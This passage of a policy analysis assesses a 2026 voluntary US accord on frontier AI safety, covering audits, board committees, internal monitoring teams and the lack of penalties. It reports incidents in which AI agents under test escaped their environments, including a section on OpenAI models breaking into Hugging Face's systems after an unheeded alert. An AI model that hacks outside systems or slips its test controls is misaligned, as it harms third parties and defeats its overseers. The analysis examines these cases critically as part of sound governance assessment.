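The December deadlines are firmer than the original text, except the one for holding a board committee meeting. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December has broken its promise, but a company that only "aims" to hold the meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise.

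### Harms to outsiders

Judged on its wording and the December deadlines, the accord partly meets three of the seven criteria and fails the other four. It is too early to judge the companies' conduct, because none of the deadlines had passed by early December.

The accord partly meets the criterion on harm to outsiders. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that the public never uses. The promise about hacking may be broader, since the wording doesn't tie it to any stage of development. It responds to accidents during tests, in which models reached systems outside the test environment. By the signing, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed such accidents, and Anthropic had reported four cases.

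Most of the dangers that the first layer names could cause a disaster or a security breach. The phrase "areas like" leaves room for others, but each company decides which to add. The four layers don't mention emotional dependence on chatbots, discrimination or military use, so a company could keep every promise without addressing them.

Monitoring "during deployment" also works only for models that a company runs itself. Nvidia releases many of its models for anyone to download, and it can't watch what people do with a copy on their own computers. The first layer has no separate promise for these models, such as stricter tests before release.

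### How much risk is acceptable

The accord fails the criterion on risk tolerance. The companies promise "robust" controls, but the four layers include no limit on the probability or severity of harm, so no one can tell how robust the controls need to be. One company could accept a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and another a one-in-a-million chance, and both could call their controls robust.

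The minimum internal standards due by 31 January could fill this gap if they include a figure. But "internal" suggests that each company will write its own, so there may be six different minimums. The December deadlines do not include publishing them.

### Promises that could visibly fail

The accord partly meets the criterion on visible breaches. Its promise about hacking is the best in the document for outsiders because it concerns a result. If a signatory's model breaks into another company's systems next year, the signatory will have broken its promise to ensure that its models do not hack. It might reply that it had intended the access, but few companies would want to admit to an intentional break-in.

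Outsiders can also check whether a company has announced a roadmap, and they can ask it to name its auditor. Most of the rest is hard for them to test. For example, whether the company has "empowered" a team depends on what happens when that team disagrees with an executive, which outsiders are unlikely to see.

The December wording may also have weakened the second layer. The accord has the internal team check whether the controls work, but the December deadline, as Stan summarises it, requires the team to "monitor model safety". A company could satisfy that with the same staff who run the controls, leaving nobody inside to check their work.

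### Who picks the auditor, and what the auditor checks

The accord partly meets the criterion on independent checking, because the companies have agreed to let outsiders assess their controls and the promise includes the word "independent". But the text quoted in news reports contains nothing that would make the auditor independent. Each company chooses its own "partner" and can presumably pay it, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before a reform made their auditors more truthful. The quoted text also doesn't limit the other business an auditor may do with the company or protect an auditor who reports bad news.

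The third layer also sets no minimum level of access. A few weeks of testing one chatbot would satisfy the wording, and so would several years inside the company with full access to its records. Because the promise refers to an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met it through their arrangements with METR and other evaluators, even if those evaluators don't examine the controls the accord describes.

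The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company planned to monitor only half of its internal tests and did so reliably, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls were operating as intended. To judge safety, the auditor would also need to assess whether the company's plan was adequate.

An auditor could judge them against an outside standard, but the four layers do not specify one. The deadlines make this worse, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. A careful auditor might use that month to criticise the drafts, but only if the company invited comments.

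The board committee is a weaker check than it sounds. An independent director is usually someone who doesn't work for the company, but directors still owe their main duties to the company and its shareholders, who may profit from an early release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors. A committee can still be useful because it gives the auditor someone to report problems to other than the managers being audited.

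### What the public will learn

The accord fails the criterion on publication. Under the fourth layer, the internal team and the auditors report to directors. None of the layers includes a report to the public, the government or a company whose systems a model has attacked. Of the five December commitments, the companies have to announce only the roadmap, which will describe plans rather than results.

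A signatory that receives a damaging report could keep it confidential and still comply with the four layers. A company may publish its audit anyway, and some evaluators' contracts already let them publish their conclusions.

### Penalties and the government's task force

The accord also fails the criterion on consequences. None of the four layers includes a penalty, and nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a release. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes it, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to stop the dangerous activity in the meantime.

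At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". That role appears to have gone to the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter.

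The task force has already been useful. Within about nine weeks of the signing, it persuaded the six companies to accept dates that the accord had lacked. It could next ask each company for its auditor's name, contract and findings. Clayton's position might also help the task force get intelligence about people who want to misuse or steal a model.

But the pledges remain voluntary, so a company can refuse these requests. The reports in the fourth layer go to directors, and the task force has no evident right to see them. Intelligence officials also have more reason than most to keep their findings secret, so the task force could become well informed without the public learning anything.

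Trump may have weakened the government's bargaining position by promising on the day of the signing that it wouldn't limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies know that the administration suspended Fable 5 in June, but the accord doesn't provide for any such action if a company breaks a promise.

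Other authorities could impose consequences. California is suing OpenAI, alleging in part that its public statements about safety were deceptive. A signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor would risk a similar lawsuit. The more specific a company's statements about the accord, the easier they will be to use in court.

### Who had a say

The people who would bear the risk had no formal part in writing the accord, so it fails the last criterion too. Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, met executives at the White House, and Trump posted the text on social media late that day. He planned to consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the agreement. The regular meetings on standards are for the companies, and news reports mention no role in them for consumer groups, workers or independent scientists.

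Elected officials took part, which gives the accord more legitimacy than rules a company writes alone. The meeting also aimed to address Americans' fears about AI, according to Rugaber and colleagues. webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wanted to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as the companies intend. People may well want that confidence, but, as with Responsible Care in the chemical industry, a better image would not prove that the companies had become safer.

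### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, before the accord existed. Reviewing that case helps show how much protection the four layers might add.

The first layer would have given OpenAI a reason to monitor more of its internal tests. OpenAI could have extended its existing monitors to the hacking evaluations or decided that its controls were robust enough.

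The second layer would probably have helped most. When on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, a separate team responsible for making sure problems got fixed might have asked why the agents still had a way to communicate. But that team would have needed to see the alert and have the authority to stop the work.

An outside auditor and a board committee would have had little time to help, because the models began breaking into Hugging Face's systems 13 days after the alert. An auditor who visited once a year or a committee that met every few months would probably have found the problem afterwards. An evaluator working inside the company throughout June might have caught it, but the third layer does not require one.

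None of the layers would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, which discovered the intrusion itself. On balance, the accord would have improved the chances of preventing the attack, but how much would have depended almost entirely on how seriously OpenAI took it.

### The case for the accord

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies meet the first deadlines, all six will have an external auditor about three months after signing. Compulsory audits in Illinois will not begin until January 2028, so auditors who start now could develop methods and train staff before then.

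The accord may also matter most for the companies that have done the least. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all scored below 25% for governance in SaferAI's study, and the accord's last three layers address much of what that score measured. A company that had promised almost nothing in these areas has now made a promise that its staff, customers and investors can cite.

Supporters can also point out that a one-page agreement leaves room to learn. Nobody yet has a settled method for auditing a frontier developer, and a detailed law might lock in a bad one. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

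The accord allows for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The signatories would find it awkward to oppose a bill that required only what they say they already do. However, the White House also presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards government action, and no federal system for approving models followed. Opponents blocked Senator Mark Warner's early-access bill in the same month as the signing. The accord sets no deadline for deciding whether to legislate.

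The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a partial welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. That reservation deserves some weight because the institute usually prefers voluntary arrangements to government rules.

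Praise from audit firms deserves less weight because they stand to sell the audits the accord calls for, and would benefit even if those audits were superficial. Their technical advice may still be good, because they know how to test controls.

### The case against it

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He thinks it is crucial to ensure that the leading companies' intentions match the broader interest of the American public. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expects such accidents to have worse consequences as models improve. His concern applies directly to the accord, because the auditor mainly checks whether controls work as the company intends.

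Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, goes further and argues that the risks will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives unsafe decisions, whose consequences the American people bear. The accord does little about that competition. A signatory that delays a release because its auditor found a problem still loses customers to the other five, and it cannot be sure that their auditors are as strict.

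Pascal's claim that nothing else can reduce the risks seems too strong, since companies have sometimes fixed faults that outside testers found, even though no law required the fixes. But he is right that the accord leaves the companies' incentives largely unchanged.

Another objection is that the accord may change very little. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking or had promised some of the accord's steps. OpenAI already had a board committee that could review release decisions, and its chief executive had promised embedded evaluators earlier in September. An assessor should therefore credit the accord only with what a company does beyond its earlier plans. Amodei said on the day of the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

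Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, has since argued for a stronger system. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for companies' own evaluations, independent third-party assessment, and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The accord includes the first two but not the third. Microsoft has its own interest in this proposal, since a rule covering only the most advanced models would apply mainly to its rivals whenever they were ahead.

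The accord is a useful first step for legislators, but it is a poor reason to postpone a law. Its most serious gaps are that it has no outside standard and no penalty, and better conduct by the companies would not make up for the missing penalty. Journalists and investors can use the accord more easily, because it gives them dated promises to ask about.

### What would change the assessment

The deadlines in the first four rows of the table come from the companies' December commitments. The companies have set no deadline for an audit, but it is reasonable to expect a finished one by the accord's first anniversary.

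| Date | Would raise the assessment | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | All six companies name their auditors and disclose who pays them, what they can see and what they may publish. | A company will not name its auditor, or picks a firm that depends on it for other business. |
| 31 December 2026 | The internal team is separate from the staff who run the controls and can stop a test. | The company gives an existing monitoring team a new name. |
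| 31 December 2026 | The roadmaps list specific controls, with a date for each. | The roadmaps repeat what the companies' frameworks already contain. |
| 31 January 2027 | The companies publish minimum standards that cover internal tests and state a risk tolerance. The board committees meet, with no executives as members. | The standards stay private, or a committee has not met and the company gives no reason. |
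| 29 September 2027 | Each company has published at least one audit report, including unfavourable findings and what it did about them. | No audit is complete, or only favourable summaries have appeared. |
| During 2027 | Congress makes the four layers compulsory and adds an outside standard and a penalty. | Congress overrides state audit laws and leaves the accord voluntary. |
| At any time | A company delays a release because of an auditor's finding, or the task force publicly reports a missed deadline. | A signatory's model breaks into an outside system and the public learns of it from the victim. |
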